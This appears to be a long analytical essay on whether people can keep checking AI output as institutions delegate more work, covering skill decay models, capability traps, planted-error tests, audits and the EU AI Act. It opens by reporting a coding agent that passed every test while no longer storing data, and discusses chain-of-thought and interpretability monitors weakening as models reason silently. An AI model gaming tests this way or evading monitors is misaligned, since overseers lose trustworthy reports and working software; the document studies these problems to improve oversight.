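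Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet the database passed every test. A proof can also omit a requirement. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original. That property is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it while saving no space.

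Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their examples support it. People still have to judge whether the proved statement is the one that matters, which requires knowing what the software is for.

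Most institutional decisions have no such statement to prove. A computer could verify that a benefit payment follows from a claimant's recorded income, but not that a witness told the truth about a layoff. It could have verified that Australia's Robodebt software averaged income as the department intended. But the fault was in the averaging rule, and a proof that the software followed it might have made the rule harder to challenge.

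### Monitoring what happens inside a model

When no proof is possible, a checker can look for signs that an AI is misbehaving. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that reading the reasoning will stop working well as a check, because models now do more of it without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

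Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models function, but now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

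One promising technique translates a model's internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. In December 2026, the Anthropic team judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has an incentive to present its monitors favourably, which makes this admission more credible.

An internal monitor could still be a useful second checker. It uses evidence beyond the model's own explanation, so it may detect a problem even when that explanation is misleading. But someone has to verify that the translation is accurate, which an ordinary reviewer cannot do. A monitor might also reveal that a model internally represents a citation as false, but it may find nothing unusual when the model has learned a wrong fact as true.

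### Does human review add much anyway?

If people are poor at catching AI errors, losing their review may not matter. The best evidence for this view is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating content.

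Recchia's study with the older chatbot fits this pattern. People who questioned the chatbot were right 71% of the time, while the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. In that setting, an office would have gotten more correct answers by removing the human reviewer.

The comparison is demanding, however, because a combination can do better than people alone and still fail to match the AI. An office also has to know whether people or the AI do better before it can drop the other, and finding that out requires people who still decide some cases themselves. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect in either direction. All the experiments predate today's AI, which could strengthen the case against human review, since people have less to add when the AI is more accurate.

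Average accuracy also measures only part of a reviewer's value. A reviewer who spoils a few good answers may still be worth having if they stop a disastrous one. Experiments that score every question equally would not measure this benefit.

An institution can get more out of human review by choosing which cases people see. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical record audits and calculated how many cases a clinician would have to review to reach a set level of reliability. Two systems were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%, probably because the second system's stated confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. An overloaded hospital might therefore prefer the second system, despite its slightly lower accuracy. But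 clinicians would rarely see errors that a system made with high confidence.

The meta-analysis also found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone. People seem to add most when they have something the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. They concluded that people had probably supplied facts the chatbot lacked, and that this advantage would shrink as models learned more. A Nevada referee's knowledge of unemployment law may lose its value in the same way. The referee's observations of a witness speaking are different, because a better model would still have only the transcript.

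## Does the ability to notice errors shrink in step with delegation?

When an office hands work to AI, its staff gain time immediately, but their skill fades over years as they practice less. The office may therefore catch more errors at first and fewer later. How far detection falls depends on how much work arrives and how much of it goes to AI.

### An office with 100 hours a week

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a benefits office has 100 staff hours a week. Writing a ruling takes one hour, and checking an AI-drafted ruling takes 0.2 hours (12 minutes). The AI drafts a share *a* of the rulings, and the staff write the rest.

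Staff skill, S, runs from 0 to 1. If the staff write every ruling, practice closes the gap to full skill at a rate of 30% a year. If they write none, skill fades at 10% a year. Both effects scale with the share of the work, so skill changes at a yearly rate of

0.3 × (1 − a) × (1 − S) − 0.1 × a × S.

It settles where the gain equals the loss, at

S = 0.3(1 − a) / [0.3(1 − a) + 0.1a].

Suppose also that a fully skilled reviewer with enough time catches every error, so the detection rate d is skill multiplied by coverage. All these rates are assumptions.

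At first, 150 rulings a week come in. Writing them all would take 150 hours, so the office falls behind and has no time to check anything. Having AI draft half of them ends the overload, because the staff then need 75 hours for writing and 15 for checking, which leaves ten to spare. Skill settles at 0.75 and every draft gets a full check, so d is also 0.75.

Then volume rises to 500 rulings and the AI drafts 90% of them. The staff spend 50 hours writing the rest, which leaves 50 hours for checking the AI's drafts, when checking them all would take 90. Coverage drops to 56%, and skill eventually settles at 0.25 and d at about 0.14.

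The shortage of time cuts d from 0.75 to about 0.42 in the first week, while skill takes nearly six years to fall halfway to its new level. A researcher who tested the office after one year would correctly conclude that, at that point, it mainly needed more reviewers.

Undetected errors rise much faster than d falls. The AI now drafts six times as many rulings, and reviewers miss 86% of the errors in them, up from 25%. The AI's error rate would have to fall by a factor of about 21 to keep the number of undetected errors from rising.

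The office could not have avoided this by continuing to delegate only half the work, because its staff cannot write 250 rulings in 100 hours. As volume grows, it has to delegate more. The table shows the smallest share of rulings the AI must draft if every draft is to be fully checked, and the detection rate once skill has settled.

| Rulings a week | Share drafted by AI | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
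| 150 | 42% | 0.81 |
| 200 | 63% | 0.64 |
| 300 | 83% | 0.38 |
| 400 | 94% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 100% | 0 |

Detection falls faster here when delegation is already high. Raising delegation from 42% to 63% lowers detection by 0.17, while the smaller step from 83% to 100% lowers it by 0.38. At 500 rulings, the staff can check everything properly only if they write nothing, and then they eventually lose the skill that makes checking worthwhile. Delegating 90% and rushing the checks, as the office did, is about the best it can do.

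This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking. If checking a draft taught them a fifth as much as writing one, skill at 90% delegation would settle at about 0.48 instead of 0.25. Customer support agents kept some of their gains when the AI went down, which suggests that people do learn from AI output in some jobs, but nobody knows how much referees learn from checking.

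### Why volume and delegation might keep rising

In the illustration, volume jumps once and then stays put. If it grew by 30% every year instead, doubling a fixed capacity would buy only the 2.6 years that Naito calculated. Naito also shows that steady hiring doesn't solve the problem, because a load that grows by a fixed percentage always overtakes capacity that grows by a fixed amount. If capacity grows each year by a share k of its starting level, the load catches up after t years, where

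(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + kt).

As before, g is the load's growth rate and s is the starting ratio of capacity to load. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds 10% of its starting capacity each year lasts 3.9 years instead of 2.6.

In simulations that relied on hiring and training alone, the load typically overtook capacity in the fifth year. But the model is uncalibrated, and this result depends partly on assuming that each item takes 10% to 40% longer to review every year. Naito has no direct evidence for that assumption. The model also doesn't account for detection getting worse under overload, which would make the outlook bleaker, or for how institutions might respond, which could make it better.

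The delegated share can rise even when volume doesn't. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who delegates some tasks and does others unaided. If the delegated share stays fixed, the person's skill settles at a single level, given by a formula of the same form as the one above. But in the paper's main model, the person delegates more whenever the AI's work scores better than their own. Their skill then falls, which makes the AI's work look even better by comparison.

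This feedback produces two stable outcomes. The person either delegates nothing and is fully skilled, or delegates everything and has no skill left. Which one they reach depends on where they start. With the paper's default settings, someone who starts out exactly as good as the AI regains full skill if they delegate slightly less than a third of their tasks, and loses it all if they delegate slightly more. With a better AI, more starting points can lead to a total loss of skill, and delegation can also seem to work for longer.

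The paper describes the model as qualitative. The model assumes that practice without AI eventually leads to perfect performance, so an imperfect AI can never beat it in the long run. This assumption may make delegation look worse than it is. If human experts level off below the AI, full delegation could produce better work, although nobody would be able to check it.

Other features of real offices could make the feedback stronger. In the main model, people see how well the AI really did, but an office that misses the AI's errors will overrate it and delegate too much. An office with a backlog may also delegate work that its staff would do better, because they can't do all of it themselves.

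### The capability trap

Factories had a similar problem long before AI. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. It treats an organization's capability as a stock that wears away without upkeep, much as skill does in the illustration.

A manager who falls short of a target can get people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Working harder helps immediately, while improvement takes months or years to pay off and reduces output in the meantime, so people under pressure skip maintenance and training. Output rises at once and capability declines only later, so the organization has what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". When output drops, the manager asks for more effort, people cut upkeep further, and the organization is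 caught in a capability trap.

Managers often overestimate how much pressure increases effort. Suppose they press for more work and get the equivalent of six extra hours per person each week, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped training. They don't see the skipped training, so they credit all six hours to greater effort, three times the true amount. When performance later declines, they conclude that people are slacking again. A related paper, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, also stresses the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the rewards.

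The same loop can work in an organization's favour. Few companies succeeded, but in those that did, leaders often set aside the time freed by higher productivity for further improvement, which freed still more time. *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract, applies the theory outside manufacturing, to American health care and the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis.

A benefits office could fall into the trap by cancelling the hours in which referees decide cases unaided. The referees would get through more drafts that month and be no worse at judging them. Case studies can't show how often this would happen, and none of these involved people checking AI. But the trap might be harder to notice in a reviewing office than in a factory. A factory with worn machines produces less, so managers know something is wrong, whereas reviewers who lose skill can get through drafts just as quickly.

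### Can checking collapse suddenly?

A gradual decline gives people some chance to notice and respond. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) shows how an organization could instead cope well with more and more work until a slightly larger surge overwhelms it.

They based their model partly on the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Bad weather, a narrow runway and garbled radio messages kept interrupting one of the crews as they prepared for takeoff. None of these problems was especially unusual, but they piled up.

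In the model, interruptions arrive at a steady rate and stay in a pile until someone resolves them. As the pile grows, it creates stress, defined as the pace needed to clear the pile on time divided by the normal pace. Moderate stress makes people work faster, which shrinks the pile, but severe stress makes them work worse, so the pile grows and creates more stress.

Rudolph and Repenning tested this with a surge lasting one minute. When interruptions arrived at 100% above the normal rate, people sped up, cleared the backlog and returned to normal. At 120% above normal, they sped up briefly, then fell further behind and never recovered, even though the surge had ended. Uneven arrivals can have the same effect. In one simulation, doubling the variation in the arrival rate led to a collapse after about an hour, although the average stayed at ten a minute.

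The threshold depends on the assumptions that unresolved work accumulates and that the backlog eventually reduces the rate at which people resolve it correctly. Spare capacity moves the threshold further away but doesn't remove it.

The second assumption comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that performance first rises and then falls as stress increases. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson derived it in 1908 by giving mice electric shocks in a maze. Critics doubt that the finding carries over to the many human situations it has been applied to, and consider terms such as "stress" too vague. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the evidence is better for tasks people must finish within minutes or hours, but concede that studies of stress lasting weeks or months often fail to find the curve.

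That concession matters for most offices that review AI. An appeals backlog builds over months, and a referee who is behind can go home and sleep. The model also covers only work that people already know how to do and must finish to survive, and it assumes they discover mistakes immediately. It therefore fits a team responding to power station alarms better than one reviewing draft rulings.

Reviewers can also keep the backlog from growing by signing drafts they haven't read. This prevents the collapse in the model because unresolved work no longer accumulates, but reviewers catch fewer errors even though they still sign many rulings. A different threshold could appear if the missed errors came back as appeals for the same staff to handle. Each missed error would then create more work and leave less time for checking, so staff would miss more errors.

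*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) predicts instead that skill falls sharply once AI capability passes a threshold. Its model resembles Huang and Vishnoi's but adds social pressure to delegate and makes relearning very slow for people who have lost nearly all their skill. In simulations, average human capability stays above 0.8 while the AI is less than 80% as capable as an expert. It drops to 0.59 when the AI reaches 85% and to 0.16 at 90%.

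The evidence for this threshold is thin. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to a single measurement. One of these, the fall in adenoma detection in Poland, may not have been forgetting. They also fitted the model to international school mathematics scores, using internet and smartphone access as a stand-in for delegation. The model fitted the average scores slightly better than a smooth curve did, but there were only seven data points and the difference was far too small to establish a sudden collapse. By their own measure, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023. Skills could take years to decline after that, but the studies of doctors since then show nothing like a collapse.

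### Verification costs and shared knowledge

Reviewers who lose skill can also take longer to check each task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) assumes that the cost of checking a task equals the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time it takes to get feedback, divided by the reviewer's experience. Halving experience then doubles the cost of each check. In the benefits office, less skilled reviewers would need more than 12 minutes per draft, so coverage would also fall.

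Catalini and colleagues argue more broadly that AI keeps making work cheaper to automate, while human time limits how cheap verification can become. A company then has reason to release unchecked work whenever checking costs more than the company would lose from errors, since other people bear the rest of the harm. They also worry about the loss of junior work, although they think realistic simulations could replace some of the practice it provides.

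These are predictions from assumed equations, and the gap need not widen everywhere. For example, a person can verify a short theorem with little effort when a computer has checked its proof, even if the proof is long. The argument is more convincing for decisions whose quality becomes clear only years later, such as whether a child is safe to return home.

Society can also lose knowledge that no single office holds. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case. A doctor who puzzles over a patient learns about that patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. If AI supplies the answer, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the profession loses that contribution, even though each doctor may still make better decisions for a while.

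In the model, general knowledge can eventually disappear if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response to it. Past some point, greater accuracy can therefore leave people worse off, while better ways of pooling what people learn always help. The danger for oversight is that reviewers and outsiders would lose the shared knowledge they use to judge answers.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort, although the result depends on it. Professional norms could keep doctors thinking, and people might spend the time they save on harder problems that add more to shared knowledge. The best-known evidence is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of that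 discussion may have moved to private chats, where the knowledge still exists but outsiders can't see it. The model in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) can produce collapse, but it can also produce healthy growth, stagnation, oscillation or a rebound.

### Forces in the other direction

The simplest correction is to use the time AI saves to check its work. In the illustration, this raised detection from 0 to 0.75, and an office with a steady volume of work could keep it there. But someone has to keep those hours from going to other tasks. Britain's asylum backlog was shrinking in spring 2026, yet specialists appear to have checked only a tiny share of the AI's interview summaries.

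Failures can also make people more careful. In the flight simulator experiments, people caught far more failures when the machine's reliability varied. In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures raised human capability 2.7-fold, because people went back to doing the work themselves. This works best for failures that nobody can overlook, such as an outage. A reviewer learns nothing from a plausible draft with one wrong fact unless someone finds the mistake. Even then, people may become alert only to that type of error.

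Liability gives institutions a financial reason to check, and Catalini and colleagues recommend it. The strength of this incentive depends on how often errors occur and how often victims discover them. Suppose 1% of drafts contain an error, victims discover one error in ten, and each discovered error costs the office $50,000. An unchecked draft then costs the office $50 on average, which easily justifies a 12-minute check costing $10. If the AI improves until only 0.1% of drafts contain an error, the expected cost falls to $5, and the check costs more than it saves even if it catches every error.

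This is the problem Yin and colleagues identified with paying reviewers for accuracy. Liability has an advantage over such payments because it falls on the institution, which can hire more reviewers or change how they work. But it may discourage the institution from looking for its own mistakes if finding them makes lawsuits against it easier.

### How to tell the patterns apart

Researchers could test whether the ability to notice errors shrinks proportionally, after a delay or suddenly by planting known mistakes in the work, called seeded errors, and measuring how many reviewers find. They would need to repeat the test over several years and record how much work each reviewer had and how much of it the AI did. Each reviewer should take the test once at the normal pace and once with as much time as they want. Reviewers who do badly only at the normal pace lack time, while those who do badly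 both times probably lack skill or effort. Offering a reward for each error found would help to tell which.

| Pattern | As delegation grows | After delegation returns to its old level |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Each increase soon brings a similar fall in detection | Detection recovers step by step |
| Delayed | Detection holds for years, then falls as practice fades or trained staff leave | Detection recovers only as people retrain |
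| Threshold | Detection barely changes, then drops sharply past some point | Detection may stay low |

The recovery test matters because a steep drop doesn't prove that there is a threshold. Detection in the benefits office falls steeply at high levels of delegation, although the formula is smooth and skill would return if the staff went back to writing rulings. Averages can also hide thresholds. If each reviewer gives up suddenly but at a different workload, detection across the office will decline gradually.

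Rudolph and Repenning suggest that a growing backlog, combined with a rise and then a fall in the amount of work people resolve, is a possible warning sign of a collapse. Many offices could check their existing records for this pattern, but they would have to count only correctly resolved cases, because an office that signs drafts unread would see its output keep rising.

Existing evidence only partly answers this question. Patent examiners granted more patents as their hours per case fell over several promotions, a change that looks more gradual than sudden. The Norwegian doctors did about as well after losing their AI as before they had it, which counts against an irreversible loss of ability, at least after fairly short use. Neither study followed people through years of growing delegation.

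A slow decline would be hard to detect even with good tests. If an office plants 50 errors a year to test its reviewers and they find about three quarters of them, the margin of error on that rate is roughly 12 percentage points. The office would notice a fall from 75% to 14% at once, but the rate could drop three points a year for several years before the results clearly showed it. To detect a fall from 75% to 65% reliably, the office would need to plant about 330 errors in each of the years it compared.

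## What keeps the ability to check from shrinking?

The right response to weak checking depends on whether an office lacks time, skill or independent information. Hardly anyone has tested possible remedies on people who review AI, so much of the evidence comes from patent offices, airports and cockpits.

### More hours per case

The strongest evidence that time improves checking comes from drug patents. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) studies "secondary" patents, which cover features other than a drug's active ingredient, such as how patients take the drug. Drug companies use these patents to delay cheaper generic versions.

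Each promotion cut an examiner's time per application by 10% to 15%. In the year after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, from an average of 86%. The share later slowly rose again, so examiners seem to adapt over time. It showed no clear change for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to research.

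In February 2010, the US Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application. Afterwards, the European Patent Office allowed a larger share of the secondary patents that US examiners had granted. The harm from promotions seemed smaller when examiners could consult the European office's search report, which suggests that independent information can partly make up for lost time.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for all 23,418 secondary applications in a year would cost about $20 million, or roughly $850 per application, and save about $32 million in lawsuits. The margin of error on the savings runs from $4 million to $47 million, so they might not cover the cost on their own. Patients and insurers would gain much more from earlier generic drugs, but Frakes and Wasserman leave open how many new drugs companies would not develop as a result. The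 calculation is simpler for a benefits office, which doesn't have to weigh fewer wrongful denials against lost innovation.

Managers may still resist thorough checking because it can take up all the time the AI saved. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who needs 11 hours to verify them. Hall expects banks to be tempted to remove the person.

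How reviewers spend the time also matters. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. That is sensible if they know the weaknesses, but the workshops recorded participants' opinions of each approach, not how many wrong grades it caught.

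### Limits on what enters review

An institution can also protect its reviewers' time by accepting less work. arXiv, the largest site for preprints, relies on volunteer moderators to screen papers before it posts them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once.

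Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The daily rate was only about 1% higher than in September, whereas growth over the previous two years had averaged nearly 3% a month. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed growth. The cap can't stop growth that comes from more people each submitting one paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that it applies only to the person who submits, so members of large collaborations can take turns.

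A cap may improve access for most authors, even if it might seem unfair to productive researchers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time, and that this delays good papers by days or weeks.

It is also easy to enforce, because counting papers doesn't require reading them. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI text they clearly haven't checked. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

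Naito proposes a more elaborate scheme that also avoids judging content. A limit on the number of submissions gives authors a reason to put more into each one, so L can rise even when V does not. Naito would therefore score each submission on features that a computer can count. For a patent application, these might be its length, its claims and its references, each measured as a multiple of the usual figure (x). With equal weights, the score is

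max(1, x₁) × max(1, x₂) × max(1, x₃).

An ordinary application scores 1 and goes straight into the queue, while one with twice the usual amount of all three gets a score of 8. The institution would also cap its reviewers' total hours, so a surge would make applicants wait longer but would not shorten reviews, and the overload would stay visible as a queue.

Applicants whose submissions score above a set threshold would have to give up time in return for the extra load they create. In Naito's example, someone has to wait at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so an application that scores eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. Naito rejects a fee as the main limit because rich applicants could pay it as often as they liked. But rich applicants could also hire people to wait, and waiting would be hardest for applicants who are disabled,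 poor or far from an office. Naito acknowledges this and offers the waiting rule only as proof that such a scheme is possible, not as a recommendation.

Fairness also depends on the institution, because a journal can turn away an author's third paper, but access to a court is a right. Naito would protect applicants by recording each submission's legal date when it arrives, giving urgent cases priority and granting hardship waivers.

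In Naito's simulations, the full scheme postpones overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. That advantage mostly disappears if applicants learn to game the score within about six years. They might well do so. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The simple limit on submissions looks more reliable, since it kept the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years when the work per submission didn't grow. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and no institution has tried the full scheme.

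### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI also do the underlying task regularly without AI. Giving them more time per review and shorter queues does little to stop their skills from fading.

Aviation has the longest experience with this idea. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in a simulator. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand during the rest of a flight. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a nonbinding safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions allowed. Three years later, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing whether pilots could fly manually and monitor automation.

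In the study of 126 pilots, recent practice was linked to better manual flying, which gives some support to such rules. But in the simulator research, manual control was the skill that survived automation best, while the thinking behind it faded more. An office that copied aviation would therefore need its staff to practise the thinking, which a referee doesn't do by typing up a ruling after the AI has found the relevant law.

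Nobody seems to have run a trial in medicine or software that assigns some staff to scheduled work without AI and then tests how many of the AI's errors they catch. The colonoscopy studies offer limited evidence, and their results conflict. Doctors in both Poland and Japan still did many colonoscopies without AI, but detection in those procedures fell only in Poland. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less skilled, scheduling more work without AI would not have solved the problem.

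Practice and checking also compete for the same staff hours. In the invented benefits office, which has 500 rulings a week and 100 staff hours, reviewers eventually catch 14% of the AI's errors. If the office adds 50 hours a week and staff still write 10% of the rulings, they can check every draft, and detection settles at 25%. If they write 15% instead, they can properly check only 88% of the drafts, but their greater skill raises detection to about 31%. Under these assumptions, the office catches a larger share of errors in the long run if staff give up some checking to practice, so a manager who looked only at coverage would choose the worse option.

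A less demanding measure is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that making people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Forming a view first therefore makes people more independent of the AI, but it can also lead them to reject good advice.

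Spatola reports related research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. A Nevada referee could guard against this without writing a full ruling. Before opening the draft, the referee could take two minutes to note who should win and which testimony decided it. The note would preserve what the referee learned at the hearing and make a mismatch with the draft hard to overlook.

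Rotating reviewers mainly addresses fatigue. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review, which fits Bainbridge's point that attention fades within half an hour. Moving a tired reviewer to another stack of AI drafts may restore some attention, but it won't preserve the skill of deciding cases unless the reviewer also works some shifts without AI.

### Planted errors and blind audits

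None of these measures shows an office whether its reviewers still catch errors. Airports test their screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then shows the screener whether they caught it. This gives managers a detection rate and screeners more targets to find, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

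The method can reveal overload as well as measure individual performance. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used projected threats at an Australian airport and found that detection fell during longer sessions when bags arrived quickly. This is close to the test that offices using AI need, because the screeners were doing their ordinary work at different speeds.

Planted images don't guarantee good security. US airports were using them in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body scans and searches as well as X-rays, so the 96% failure rate doesn't apply to X-ray screening alone. Managers therefore shouldn't judge a whole checkpoint by how well screeners spot planted images.

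Screeners can also learn what the planted images look like. The same could happen with AI drafts, because planted errors would tend to be simple ones, such as wrong dates, unless an expert wrote plausible misreadings of the law. Reviewers might get good at finding wrong dates, and the office's measured detection rate would rise while real errors still got through. To prevent this, the office could plant copies of mistakes that appeals or audits had uncovered, and replace them often. It would also have to make sure that no planted error ended up in a real decision.

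American Banker reports that the consultant Leigh Coney recommends sharing the results of planted-error tests anonymously with the whole team. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break, a rotation or retraining when they miss errors, but warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to evaluate performance. Staff who expect punishment have good reason to warn each other about the planted errors. Yin and colleagues propose paying for each planted error found, which might also encourage staff to warn each other.

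A blind audit avoids the problem of artificial errors. Someone takes a random sample of cases and decides each one from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. The office then investigates any disagreement. Frakes and Wasserman in effect used the European Patent Office as a blind auditor. A disagreement doesn't always mean somebody made a mistake, because competent people can read the same evidence differently.

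Audits become very time-consuming as AI improves. The table assumes that an audit takes half an hour per case and that the office wants to find 50 errors in the AI's original drafts. Fifty is still a small number for estimating a detection rate.

| Share of drafts with an error | Cases to audit | Auditor hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 25,000 |

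At an error rate of 0.1%, the audit would occupy more than a dozen people for a year. Planting 50 errors takes about the same work whatever the AI's error rate, so for very accurate AI it may be the only practical way to measure how often errors are caught. A small blind audit is still useful in that case because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### Checks from outside

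Reviewers in the same office share its habits, so outsiders can find errors that even a well-run internal audit misses. Appeals, the most familiar outside check, work best when people see the AI's reasons and have help challenging them, as the Spanish and Australian cases showed. The EU's AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions that significantly affect them, but an explanation will help a claimant only if a person still has the time and authority to hear the appeal.

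Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners more time to review drug patents would lead to earlier patent expiry, and that lawsuits would have achieved 68% of that effect. Generic drug companies have the money and motive to sue, but a claimant who loses a few weeks of benefits usually has neither. A benefits office should therefore expect appeals to catch a much smaller share of its mistakes.

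Public auditors can examine a system before a victim complains or anyone notices its errors, which courts seldom do. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements. But it mostly assessed whether agencies had suitable controls, and an agency can have good controls on paper while its reviewers miss most of the errors.

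AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access very similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

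This adds independent information, because the evaluators can see things that an outsider testing the public product cannot. The redactions are hard to assess, since a reader can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or the main reason for concern. It would help if evaluators could always state whether a redaction had weakened their conclusion. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, while these evaluators need the company's agreement. The evaluators also study the AI company and its models, so they won't discover that a benefits office has stopped reading its drafts.

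### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

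These duties were due to apply in August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as decisions on benefits and asylum, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The high-risk list does not include academic peer review or ordinary coding agents, although reviewers of papers and code have handed over a lot of judgment to AI.

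The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum detection rate, time per case or amount of practice. Mitchell and colleagues criticize frameworks like this for describing what overseers should do without considering whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An agency that adopted this standard could no longer show that its oversight was effective just by pointing to a reviewer and an override button.

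In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Requiring human oversight can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets a government adopt a flawed system without having to defend it. The reviewer also becomes a convenient person to blame. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

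One reply is that without the requirement, agencies might automate decisions completely instead of abandoning the software. If an agency would have used the system anyway, a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors is better than none. This is a fair point about systems already in use, but it doesn't answer Green's worry about systems that agencies adopt because a reviewer makes them look safe.

Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but they think better tools, training and organisation can make it effective. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, so the remaining disagreement is largely about who has to prove what before an agency can start using a system. I think Green is right that the agency should have to provide the proof, because it chose the system and controls the data needed to test its reviewers.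 But the public review he proposes has limits too. Robodebt went to Cabinet with a false assurance that it needed no change in the law, and a busy legislature could approve a weak oversight plan just as easily.

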